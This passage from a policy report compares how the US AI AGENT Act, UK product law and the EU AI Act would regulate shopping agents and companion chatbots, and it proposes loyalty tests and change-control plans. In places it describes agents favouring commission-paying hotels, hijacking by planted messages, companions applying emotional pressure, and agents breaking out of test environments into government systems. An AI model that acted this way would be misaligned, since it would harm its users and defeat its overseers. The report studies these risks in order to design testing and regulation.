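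Confirmations can catch some of these errors, but only if people read them. Citigroup's trader, a professional who handled large sums, approved an order more than 3,000 times too large. A shopper who has approved forty correct grocery orders is unlikely to check the next one carefully. The threshold for confirmation should therefore be high enough to make requests rare. About one in ten agent orders on Forter's network exceeds $500, so with a threshold at that amount, a household whose agent makes 100 similar purchases a year would receive about ten requests instead of 100.

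ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. A hotel agent could similarly require its user to type the arrival date or the total price, which is a nuisance but hard to do without checking the booking. Operators could test whether this works before release by showing 200 volunteers a series of correct bookings followed by one for the wrong month, and counting how many approve it.

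## The AI AGENT Act: registration and a duty of loyalty for shopping agents

A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose, but it does not stop the agent from favouring a hotel that pays the agent's operator a commission. The AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, would require shopping agents to put their users' interests first and the largest websites to let those agents in. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026.

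That discussion draft, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is as long as the introduced bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the bill describes the same main parts as the draft has, although Warner may have changed some wording.

### The right to bring an outside agent

The draft would let every user of a large online platform appoint a "custodial user agent", software the user has expressly authorised to deal with the platform. The user's permission must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The agent could shop, post content and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, which would include Amazon.

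*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) compares the idea to the 1968 Carterfone decision, which required telephone monopolies to let customers attach their own equipment to the network. Warner proposed something similar for social media in 2019, but Congress did not pass it.

Platforms would have to maintain an interface for outside agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If a platform connects its own shopping assistant, it would have to offer rivals a connection that works equally well. It could limit or charge for heavy traffic, but the fee would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access.

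A platform could refuse an agent if the operator has not registered, the user has withdrawn consent, the agent fails the platform's published privacy and security standards, or the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud. The platform would have to report its reasons to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and give the operator time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The operator could appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence does not support it. The draft sets no deadline for deciding an appeal, so a platform could keep a rival's agent out for an entire Christmas season.

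### Registration, removal and certification

An operator, even a person who runs an agent only for themselves, must register with the FTC before the agent uses a platform's interface. The FTC may allow registration by self-attestation, in which the operator confirms that it meets the terms. The FTC or a certification body must then evaluate the registration within 180 days. An agent could apparently serve millions of people for almost six months before anyone outside the company examined it.

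The registration scheme is closest to self-declaration, with a compulsory check of each registration afterwards. No provision requires a new evaluation when the operator replaces the model inside the agent, although a new model can change what the agent buys. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the register as one of "trusted, secure AI agents", so shoppers could take a listing to mean that somebody had tested the agent.

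The FTC could remove an operator from the register if the operator or its agent breached the Act's duties. Platforms may refuse unregistered agents, so removal could shut an agent out of the country's largest websites, much as removal from the app stores shuts out a companion app in China. Goodman doubts that the FTC is independent enough to hold this power. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's authority to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so an administration could pressure the FTC to favour some operators over others.

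Certification is optional. The FTC may recognise independent bodies that publish standards at least as strict as the Act's duties and periodically assess whether agents meet them. A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so if the FTC accused a certified agent of favouring one hotel chain, it would have to produce enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

That protection is reasonable only if the certificate is based on good tests. The draft excludes a certification body that gets most of its revenue from a single operator or platform, but a body could still earn all its income from ten operators in equal shares. Those operators could switch to a more lenient competitor.

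### What an agent would owe its user

The law requires a fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, to put another person's interests ahead of their own. A shopkeeper is not a fiduciary and may recommend the more profitable of two televisions, as long as it isn't done deceptively. A fiduciary has a duty of loyalty, which rules out self-dealing, and a duty of care, which requires competent work.

Warner's office calls the agent's duties "fiduciary-like". Under the draft, an agent must:

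- not benefit itself at the user's expense or cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm;
- act consistently with the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- use the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- protect the user's data and use it only as reasonably necessary for the service, never for advertising, profiling or sale;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
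- not hand its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

These duties restrict how an operator can treat its own customers. Suppose an agent reads in a user's email that her employer will pay up to $400 a night for a hotel. The agent may not use this to choose a more expensive room that earns the operator more, and the operator may not sell the information to hotels.

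No contract, terms of service or consent from the user can waive the duties. This is stricter than ordinary fiduciary law, under which a client can usually accept a conflict of interest after full disclosure. The stricter rule makes sense for consumer software, because most people would click "I agree" without reading what they were giving up. The draft is more lenient in another respect. It forbids an agent to benefit only when the benefit is "to the detriment of the user", whereas a lawyer who secretly takes a fee from the other side breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing.

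The draft formally places the duties on the agent, which is software and cannot pay a fine. The operator must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes an agent's breaches to the operator when they form a "pattern or practice". An operator that takes such measures might therefore face no penalty for a single booking that breaches the duty of loyalty.

### A commission from one of two hotels

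Suppose a user asks an agent for a room in New York near a meeting. Two hotels suit her equally well. The Harbour costs $200 a night and pays no commission, while the Park costs $210 and pays the agent's operator 10%, or $21. The agent's choice can be written as a score for each hotel:

score = value to the user − price + (w × commission)

Here w is the weight the agent gives to its operator's income. A loyal agent has a w of zero, so it books the Harbour. If w is 0.5, the commission adds $10.50 to the Park's score, which outweighs the extra $10 in price, so the agent books the Park. The user loses $10 and the operator gains $21.

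The draft does not ban commissions. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) suggests that operators could earn money from affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, if the agent has not "subordinated a consumer's interests to its own". The result depends on whether the user ends up worse off:

| Situation | Agent books the Park | Likely result under the draft |
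|---|---|---|
| The rooms are equally good and the Park costs $10 more | The user loses $10 | Breach of loyalty |
| The Park costs $10 more but saves a $25 taxi ride | The user gains $15 | Allowed |
| The rooms and prices are the same | The user loses nothing | Probably allowed |

In all three cases, the user may never learn about the commission. The agent has to record its actions, but the draft does not expressly require it to disclose commissions or list the hotels it rejected. Few people would complain about losing $10 even if they knew. But over a million nights, users would lose $10 million and the operator would earn $21 million. Regulators would therefore have to look for this kind of disloyalty themselves.

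### Whether anyone could test for loyalty

Goodman argues that it is very hard to keep agents loyal and to verify their loyalty. Shoppers have conflicting preferences about price, quality and ethics, and an agent may have to guess how to weigh them. A plausible but wrong guess may look the same as favouritism, and the agent's own explanation of its choice is not reliable evidence.

For commissions, at least, a tester can distinguish disloyalty from honest mistakes without asking the agent to explain itself. The tester would give the agent many pairs of hotels and randomly attach a commission to one hotel in each pair. An honest mistake about what the user wants should not depend on which hotel pays, so a loyal agent would choose the paying hotel about half the time. About 800 trials would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%. A simulated retail conversation cost 61 cents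 in 2024, so at that price the trials would cost less than $500.

The test has limits. Only the operator can reassign commissions in a working copy of its system. If the operator had trained the agent on bookings that favoured one chain, the preference might remain after the commission moved to a competitor. The test would also not measure care, such as whether the agent checks the dates. But it shows that a certification body could turn part of the duty of loyalty into a measurable requirement.

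The broader duties would remain open to interpretation, but courts could still apply them, as they have long judged case by case whether a trustee acted prudently. Goodman also thinks that a law can come before the technology needed to enforce it if public institutions support that technology's development. Under the draft, the standards institute NIST would have 180 days to identify open technical standards, or publish model ones, for verifiable permissions and auditable records. A record of every click would show what the agent did, but not necessarily why.

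### What the bill leaves out

The draft requires no performance test before registration. An operator could register an agent that often books the wrong week, and the duty of care would matter only after users had suffered from the mistakes. The draft also requires no spending cap or confirmation screen. It lets the FTC set special terms for agents in particular commercial settings because of risks to privacy, money or safety. The FTC could perhaps use this power to require hard limits, but it would not have to.

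Another bill in Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, would require frontier models to undergo tests led by the National Security Agency before release. Warner told the Senate that the most advanced systems "deserve a higher standard of security" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). These tests mainly cover hacking and national security, so they would not provide the testing that shopping agents lack.

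The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an agent errs. Users could complain to the FTC, which would enforce the Act as it does its rules against unfair or deceptive practices and count each affected user as a separate violation. But the draft gives users no right to sue, unlike California's SB 1119 and the bill on AI-generated sexual images in Warner's package. The draft would create a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes. The group's task covers harm to businesses and the government but does not mention harm to consumers.

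### Platform security and advertising

An agent with access to someone's account gives attackers another way in. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers ask how much compulsory access would increase this risk for platforms. Warner's office says in its section-by-section summary that registration would keep out malicious apps, such as the one Cambridge Analytica used to collect people's data. Platforms could also enforce their own security standards and limit an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

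This addresses the objection about operators with a bad record better than the one about prompt injection. An honest operator can register an agent that a planted message could hijack, and self-attestation would not expose the weakness. A platform could require evidence that the agent resists such attacks, and its security test might then be the only real test the agent faces before shopping there. The right of appeal matters because the platform may also be the agent's competitor.

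Advertising is a harder conflict to resolve because platforms earn money by showing products to people, and an agent that works only for its user may ignore advertisements and impulse offers. Warner's office notes that operators could charge subscriptions or show advertisements based on the current request rather than a user profile. Those options are for companies that offer agents, but a shop that loses advertising income could not recover it through access fees, because the draft ties those fees to the cost, complexity and risk of access.

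Losing advertising income does not in itself harm consumers, who may get cheaper or more suitable products, but some shops might raise prices to replace it. Sellers could also shift their efforts to influencing agents, and the experiments with rewritten product descriptions suggest that this can work. The duty of care would then have to cover how well an agent resists sales tactics written for machines.

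### Amazon's attempt to shut out a customer's agent

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI start-up, shows what happens without such a law. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow this. Perplexity did not send the signal that would have identified the assistant as an AI agent and let Amazon block it.

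In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that undermined its advertising and upselling. On 9 March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon during the lawsuit. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

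On 4 August the court cancelled the injunction. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The anti-hacking law applies to a person or company that gains access, and the court treated the assistant as a tool, so the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

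The court distinguished an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The judges in that case assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and mainly considered whether it had permission. The new decision depends on how Comet works, so the result might be different for an agent that opens Amazon's website in a browser on its operator's servers.

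Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling, which sent the case back to the district court, therefore stands. It concerns a temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case.

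The decision also does not require Amazon to admit Comet. Amazon can still try to block the assistant by technical means, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* predicts that companies will rely more on their terms of service. S. 5051 would instead require large platforms to admit agents that identify themselves and accept duties to their users.

Some operators may now find that bargain less attractive. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers note that the bill does not address agents that, like Comet, control a user's browser and act as the user. The bill provides a separate way for registered agents to access shops, but most agent orders on Forter's network go through shops' ordinary pages. If an agent can keep using those pages without registering, its operator may try to avoid the duties too. Congress could prevent this by applying the duties to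 any agent that shops for a consumer, however it reaches the shop.

### Other federal bills and the prospects for S. 5051

Two other Senate bills concern chatbots. A committee sent the GUARD Act, which covers chatbots and minors, to the full Senate in May 2026. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act followed in July, two days after Warner's bill.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says they plan to require independent testing of advanced AI systems and strengthen consumer protection. They may also clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. These plans could fill the main gaps in S. 5051, but the report identified no specific bill. A testing law for "advanced" systems might cover only frontier models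 and leave out the shopping agents built on them.

S. 5051 is still before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only senator who introduced it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Warner could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where his party will have a majority, but President Trump could still veto it.

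## Medicines, air fryers and the EU AI Act: permission or self-declaration

The AI AGENT Act would allow agents onto the largest shopping sites without a performance test. In November 2026, British parliamentarians asked for chatbots to be tested before release, as medicines and air fryers are. A medicine needs a licence, while an air fryer needs only its maker's own declaration. The EU AI Act extends self-declaration to AI, but it requires an assessment only for listed uses, which do not include booking hotels or keeping someone company.

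### How a medicine gets permission

To sell a new medicine in Britain, a company needs a licence called a marketing authorisation from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). After laboratory and animal studies, the company tests the medicine on people in three phases. In phase 1, it typically gives the medicine to a few dozen healthy volunteers to learn which doses are safe. In phase 2, it looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients. In phase 3, it compares the medicine with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company also needs the regulator's approval before the trials begin.

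The regulator then reviews the evidence on quality, safety and effectiveness. This can take 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, and if the evidence is ambiguous, the medicine stays off the market.

Developing a medicine often takes ten years or more, and most medicines that enter human trials never reach patients. Estimates of the cost per approved medicine, including spending on those that fail, range from several hundred million dollars to more than two billion. Delays also harm patients whom a medicine would have helped sooner.

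### How an air fryer gets its CE mark

The maker of a mains appliance does most of the regulator's work itself:

1. It works out how the appliance could give someone a shock, start a fire or cause another injury.
2. It tests a sample, usually against a published standard. For example, a tester may disable the thermostat and check that the appliance does not catch fire.
3. It puts the design, the risk analysis and the test results in a technical file.
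4. It signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Britain also has its own mark, UKCA, but still accepts CE for most goods.
5. It keeps the file for ten years and shows it to inspectors who ask for it.

The CE mark is therefore the maker's own claim, although many shoppers take it for a seal of approval. Many makers pay a laboratory to run the tests, but the law does not require them to. If the product follows a recognised standard, inspectors must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it does not.

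| | Medicine | Mains appliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it may go on sale | The regulator | The maker |
| If no official examines it | It stays off the market | It goes on sale |
| Main evidence | Trials on people | Tests against a standard |
| Usual time before sale | Years | Weeks or months |
| Typical mistake | A useful product arrives late | An unsafe product reaches homes |

### How each regime finds what its tests missed

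Even a phase 3 trial with thousands of patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 50,000. So doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA can then add a warning, restrict who may take the medicine or withdraw it.

Such reports can reveal strange new harms, but they can easily miss an increase in a common one. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of the people who took it were older and might have had one anyway. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a new randomised trial showed the increase. Depression is also common, so a reporting scheme for companion chatbots could miss a rise among their users. The scheme would still be worth having, but it could not replace a randomised comparison during a staged release.

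Accidents, complaints and inspectors' spot checks reveal faults in appliances. The maker must warn the authorities about a dangerous product and, if necessary, recall it. This process can be slow. In 2015 Whirlpool warned that fluff could catch fire in millions of tumble dryers sold in Britain since 2004. It offered repairs at first, and recalled the remaining machines only in 2019, after the government said it intended to order a recall.

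An AI agent is much easier to recall than a tumble dryer, because the operator knows who uses it and can switch it off or restore the previous version for everyone within minutes. Its faults are harder to detect, though, because people notice a burning dryer but may never learn that their agent overlooked a better hotel.

Licensing would also fit agents poorly because it assumes a stable product. A tablet sold ten years after approval contains the same active ingredient as the one in the trials. If a developer updates its agent every month, a 210-day review would span about seven versions, and officials would be approving an agent that its developer already wanted to replace. Permission makes most sense where the harm is severe and irreversible. Some risks of companion chatbots fit that description much better than a wrong hotel booking, where a spending cap can keep the loss small.

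The medicines regulator, the MHRA, already oversees some chatbots. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat illness, and higher-risk devices need an independent assessment. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression must meet these rules, but one sold as a friend does not have to, even if a depressed person uses both in the same way. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (October 2026) announced the next phase of AI Airlock, the agency's programme for testing ways to regulate AI medical devices.

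### A chatbot in a toy and a chatbot in a browser

British product-safety law treats a chatbot differently depending on whether it comes inside an object. On 20 November 2026, campaigners delivered a letter from 52 MPs and peers to Downing Street, asking the Business Secretary to use existing powers to halt sales of children's AI chatbot toys until they are proven safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). One plush bunny, sold on Amazon and eBay for children aged three and over, had given sexual replies to innocent questions when a campaign group tested it. The campaigners say Amazon took the bunny off sale for only about 48 hours. The government said it was "urgently investigating".

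The letter asks for a ban on all chatbot toys until someone proves them safe, which goes further than recalling one bad toy. Toymakers can usually assess their own products, as makers of air fryers do. The ban would move chatbot toys towards the medicines model.

The main new statute is the Product Regulation and Metrology Act, in force since 21 July 2025. It defines a product as a tangible item but lets ministers set requirements for intangible components such as software, according to Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025). The Act covers toys, and its requirements can extend to digital elements "embedded in or associated with a product" (Burges Salmon, *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025*).

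If a company puts the same AI character in a teddy bear and on a website, ministers could use the Act to require testing of what the character says to children through the bear, but not through the website. An app sold to control the bear would probably count as associated with it. An assistant preinstalled on a phone might count as part of the phone, but a chatbot opened in the phone's browser would not. An agent that books hotels through a website also falls outside the Act. These distinctions have little to do with how much harm the software can do.

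Even for the bear, the Act does little by itself. Freshfields' *The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act enters into force* notes that the Act is an enabling law whose practical effect depends on regulations ministers have yet to make. Older toy rules deal mainly with hazards such as choking, fire and toxic chemicals. A new regulation would have to specify what testers should ask a talking toy, how long they should question it, and which answers count as failures.

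Other British law applies to the chatbot in the browser, including the consumer law that the CMA enforces. But few rules cover selling AI. A witness quoted in evidence published by the UK Parliament said such rules exist only in "safety domains, like medicine". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law "patchy and confused" and objects that large developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses are often less able to find a fault. For example, a small hotel that rents a booking agent cannot examine the model inside it.

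### What the Commons business committee wants

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. They include the lack of evidence of safety before release, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The MPs recommend ways to close each gap and suggest that Britain may also need a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

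The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models only with the companies' cooperation. The committee notes that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will get access to a model before release, or that anyone will act when the government and company assessments disagree.

Requiring evidence before release and giving a regulator the power to halt deployment would amount to a licence only if the company had to wait for the regulator's answer before launching. A company could instead have to submit its evidence but be free to launch the next day. The two proposals also depend on each other. A regulator that can stop a chatbot only after proving that it causes harm may need years, because it will face the same difficulty as researchers trying to establish whether heavy use causes loneliness. If it can stop any product that lacks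 the required evidence, it only has to show that the evidence is missing or inadequate.

The committee is mainly concerned with frontier AI and cites recent cases in which agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems. To cover everyday errors, such as a booking for the wrong week, Parliament would have to extend the requirement to finished products or write the duty to prevent harm more broadly.

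Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered MPs' questions on AI on 30 November. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), posted by the business committee's chair, sets out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. Independent experts would check how well developers manage risks, and might work inside the AI companies. Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency. They are not a bill and would not yet oblige anyone to test a chatbot.

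### The EU AI Act as product law

The EU AI Act regulates software directly, whether it runs in a toy bear or a browser. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that "agent" is not a legal term in the Act, but that AI agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori calls the Act "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. The Act has the main parts of the appliance regime, including harmonised standards, declarations by the maker and the CE mark.

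Most duties for a finished product fall on its "provider", the company that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. If a travel site builds a hotel agent on another company's general-purpose model, the Act makes the travel site responsible for the agent and the model's developer responsible for the model. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they sell there, so the Act applies to a British travel site with French customers.

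#### Prohibited manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

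A hotel agent that secretly favours hotels paying a commission may well deceive its user, but a loss of $10 is hardly significant harm. The companion that keeps someone talking for another 98 seconds by hinting at "one more thing" would probably not be a breach either, for the same reason. The Act's preamble recognises that harm can accumulate over time, so a companion that kept a teenager up late every night for months would be a stronger case. The clearest breach would be a companion that persuaded an isolated user to hand over their savings or talked them out of seeking medical help.

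The ban is therefore much narrower than China's rule against emotional manipulation or California's conversation rules for children. It prohibits the worst conduct but does not cover a good deal of everyday pressure.

#### Disclosure

Under Article 50, people who deal directly with an AI system must be told that it is an AI by the start of the interaction, unless this is obvious. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology firm, noted in May that the agreement to amend the Act left that date unchanged.

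The user of a hotel agent generally knows it is an AI, but a receptionist it calls to ask for a late check-in may not, so the agent should introduce itself as one. A companion must also make clear that it is an AI, though Article 50 does not require any reminders later in the conversation.

#### Whether either product is high-risk

The pre-release assessment applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review summarises. Annex I lists products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices, machinery and toys. An AI system is generally high-risk under Annex I if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment.

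Neither annex lists hotel booking. The agent could become high-risk if the travel site also used it to decide which customers may pay in instalments, because judging people's creditworthiness is listed. Similarly, Nannini and colleagues classify most customer-service agents as subject only to disclosure rules and other general laws, unless they take part in credit or insurance decisions.

An ordinary text companion is not on the list either. Annex III does include systems that recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Replying kindly to the typed words "I'm miserable" does not use biometric data, but adding a feature that infers misery from a trembling voice probably would, and could make the companion high-risk. A companion sold as a treatment could also be high-risk as a medical device.

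As a result, the Act may require an assessment because of a chatbot's voice but does not require one because of its personality. In the trials described earlier, however, a chatbot's warmth had a clearer effect on attachment than its voice had on any outcome.

### What the self-assessment would require of a hotel agent

Suppose that the EU added hotel agents to the high-risk list. The industry federation FEDIL summarises the main duties on high-risk systems, most of which have an obvious meaning for such an agent:

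- Risk management would require the company to list what could go wrong, such as a wrong date or a message planted on a hotel's web page, and to test and reduce each risk.
- Automatic logging would produce an audit log of what the agent did.
- Human oversight would mean that a person could understand, override and stop the agent, perhaps with a confirmation before payment and an off switch.
- Accuracy would require tests of how often it books the right room, and the company would have to state the results in its instructions.
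- A quality management system would assign responsibility for testing, updates and complaints.

The company would put the evidence in a technical file, declare that the agent conforms, attach the CE mark and enter the agent in an EU database. For most stand-alone uses, it would not need an outside assessor. But the maker of a companion that recognises emotions from voices may do its own assessment only if it applies the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it needs an independent body to do the assessment.

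The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to make such words usable. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the draft on quality management had completed its public consultation, while the drafts on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity had not reached that stage. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. The finished standards may still describe procedures better than results, because one document has to cover recruitment software, border control and exam marking.

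Nannini and colleagues argue that a cybersecurity standard for systems that use tools must cover the agent's permissions, and that software outside the model should keep these to a minimum. This expected requirement amounts to a hard limit and would suit a hotel agent very well. The card token in the earlier hotel example, which works only up to a set total, would be good evidence of compliance.

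### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but many of the standards were not ready. The EU postponed the duties in Regulation 2026/1744. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the regulation to 24 July 2026, with effect from 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new timetable.

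| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including manipulation that causes significant harm |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure that a chatbot or agent is an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in the regulated products in Annex I |

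According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the provisional agreement on the amendments included a ban on AI designed to produce intimate images of people without their consent. This could affect a companion app that creates pictures of real people. The other changes matter less to consumer agents, because most had no high-risk duties to postpone, but a company that sells an emotion-reading voice companion has 16 more months to meet its duties.

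Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Soares reports that since August the office has been able to ask developers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them. The EU already has a form of the stopping power that British MPs want, but it works best when a company has breached a specific duty. A hotel agent that often books the wrong week does not breach the ban on manipulation or the disclosure rule. The authorities would have to rely on consumer law, and the customer would have to claim compensation, perhaps under the separate product liability directive if it covers that kind of loss.

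### Should consumer agents need an assessment?

Most consumer agents fall outside the Act's high-risk rules because it sorts AI mainly by the field in which people use it. Legislators applied those rules to fields where a bad decision could deprive someone of a job, a loan or their liberty. Shopping and conversation looked harmless by comparison, and when the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, few chatbots could spend money or keep up a relationship for months.

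There is a reasonable case for keeping it that way. A wrong hotel booking is usually a small loss, and consumer law already applies. The Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission put the cost of creating a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. Large developers could absorb these costs more easily than a start-up with a better agent. Because the standards are unfinished, an assessment might also consist largely of paperwork.

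One reason for change is that losses too small for anyone to complain about add up over millions of bookings. A published test could reveal them, whereas enforcing consumer law mostly depends on evidence that the agent's maker has no duty to collect. The case for change is stronger for companions, because they may harm someone's health. It seems odd that software for sorting job applications will need a risk assessment but a companion that a lonely person talks to every evening will not.

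Between no duties and the full set of high-risk duties, the EU could require a short self-declaration for any consumer agent that can pay without asking. It would cover the agent's error rate, its resistance to planted messages and its hard limits. The CE regime already sets different requirements for different products, and an agent that only compares hotels could remain exempt. For companions, the declaration could include how often they respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure, plus the results of a human trial once the service is large. This would be cheaper than the full regime, and regulators would learn more from it because inspectors could measure each item again.

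With self-declaration, as with air fryers, a careless or dishonest company could still declare almost anything. Stakelogic's slots show that even an easily measured limit can go unchecked. Self-declaration works only if inspectors buy products, test them and punish false declarations often enough that companies expect it.

### When the product changes after approval

An air fryer stays the same after it leaves the factory, but the company behind an agent may replace its model every few weeks. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change after release that the company did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it takes over the provider's duties. These rules don't apply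 to an ordinary hotel agent, so the travel site can replace the model without reassessing anything.

Some agents also change without an update. A companion that remembers its user's conversations may behave quite differently after six months, so each user could in effect have a different product. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its drift is untraceable. A test on a new account would miss this drift, so testers could also fill some accounts with months of simulated conversations and test those.

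Under the Act, a company can avoid constant reassessment by defining future changes in advance and including them in its first assessment. If the system later learns or changes as planned, those changes do not count as substantial modifications.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has a more developed version. Congress authorised it in 2022 to approve "predetermined change control plans" along with a device. Under the agency's guidance for AI software, a plan has three parts:

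1. a description of the changes the company intends to make;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each new version must meet;
3. an assessment of the plan's benefits and risks, and how the company will control the risks.

Suppose a company's software examines eye scans for damage caused by diabetes. The plan might let the company retrain it on images from a new camera, as long as it still detects at least 90% of cases in a test set the developers have not seen. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. The plan does not cover a version that fails the test or one that looks for a different disease.

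This approach could work for a hotel agent. The travel site would specify that it may replace the model if the new version makes no more errors than the old one, cannot exceed the payment limits and still asks before making a non-refundable booking. Suppose the old version gets 1% of bookings wrong, and the site wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. It would need about 7,700 simulated bookings for each version, according to the formula used above for chatbot trials. The comparison would cost less than $10,000 at 61 cents per booking, the price of a simulated retail conversation in 2024, but the tasks would have to be varied enough to represent real requests.

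The plan should compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version originally assessed. Otherwise, an agent whose error rate rose by 0.2 percentage points with each monthly update could add 2.4 points in a year without ever failing a test. The plan should always exclude changes such as letting the agent spend without confirmation or opening an adult companion to teenagers, because the original evidence doesn't cover them.

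An FDA reviewer has to accept the criteria in a company's plan for product changes before the company can use them. Under the AI Act, a company that assesses its own product also judges its own plan, and could set criteria that almost any update would meet. A regulator could reduce this risk without reviewing every plan by publishing minimum criteria for common changes, such as replacing the model.

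Both approaches depend on the company controlling the updates. If a travel site rents its model, the developer may replace it, and the new version may choose differently, as Gemini's did in the mock shop. To follow any change plan, the site would need a contract that keeps the old model available until the new one has passed its tests.

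## Driverless cars: staged permits and a named responsible company

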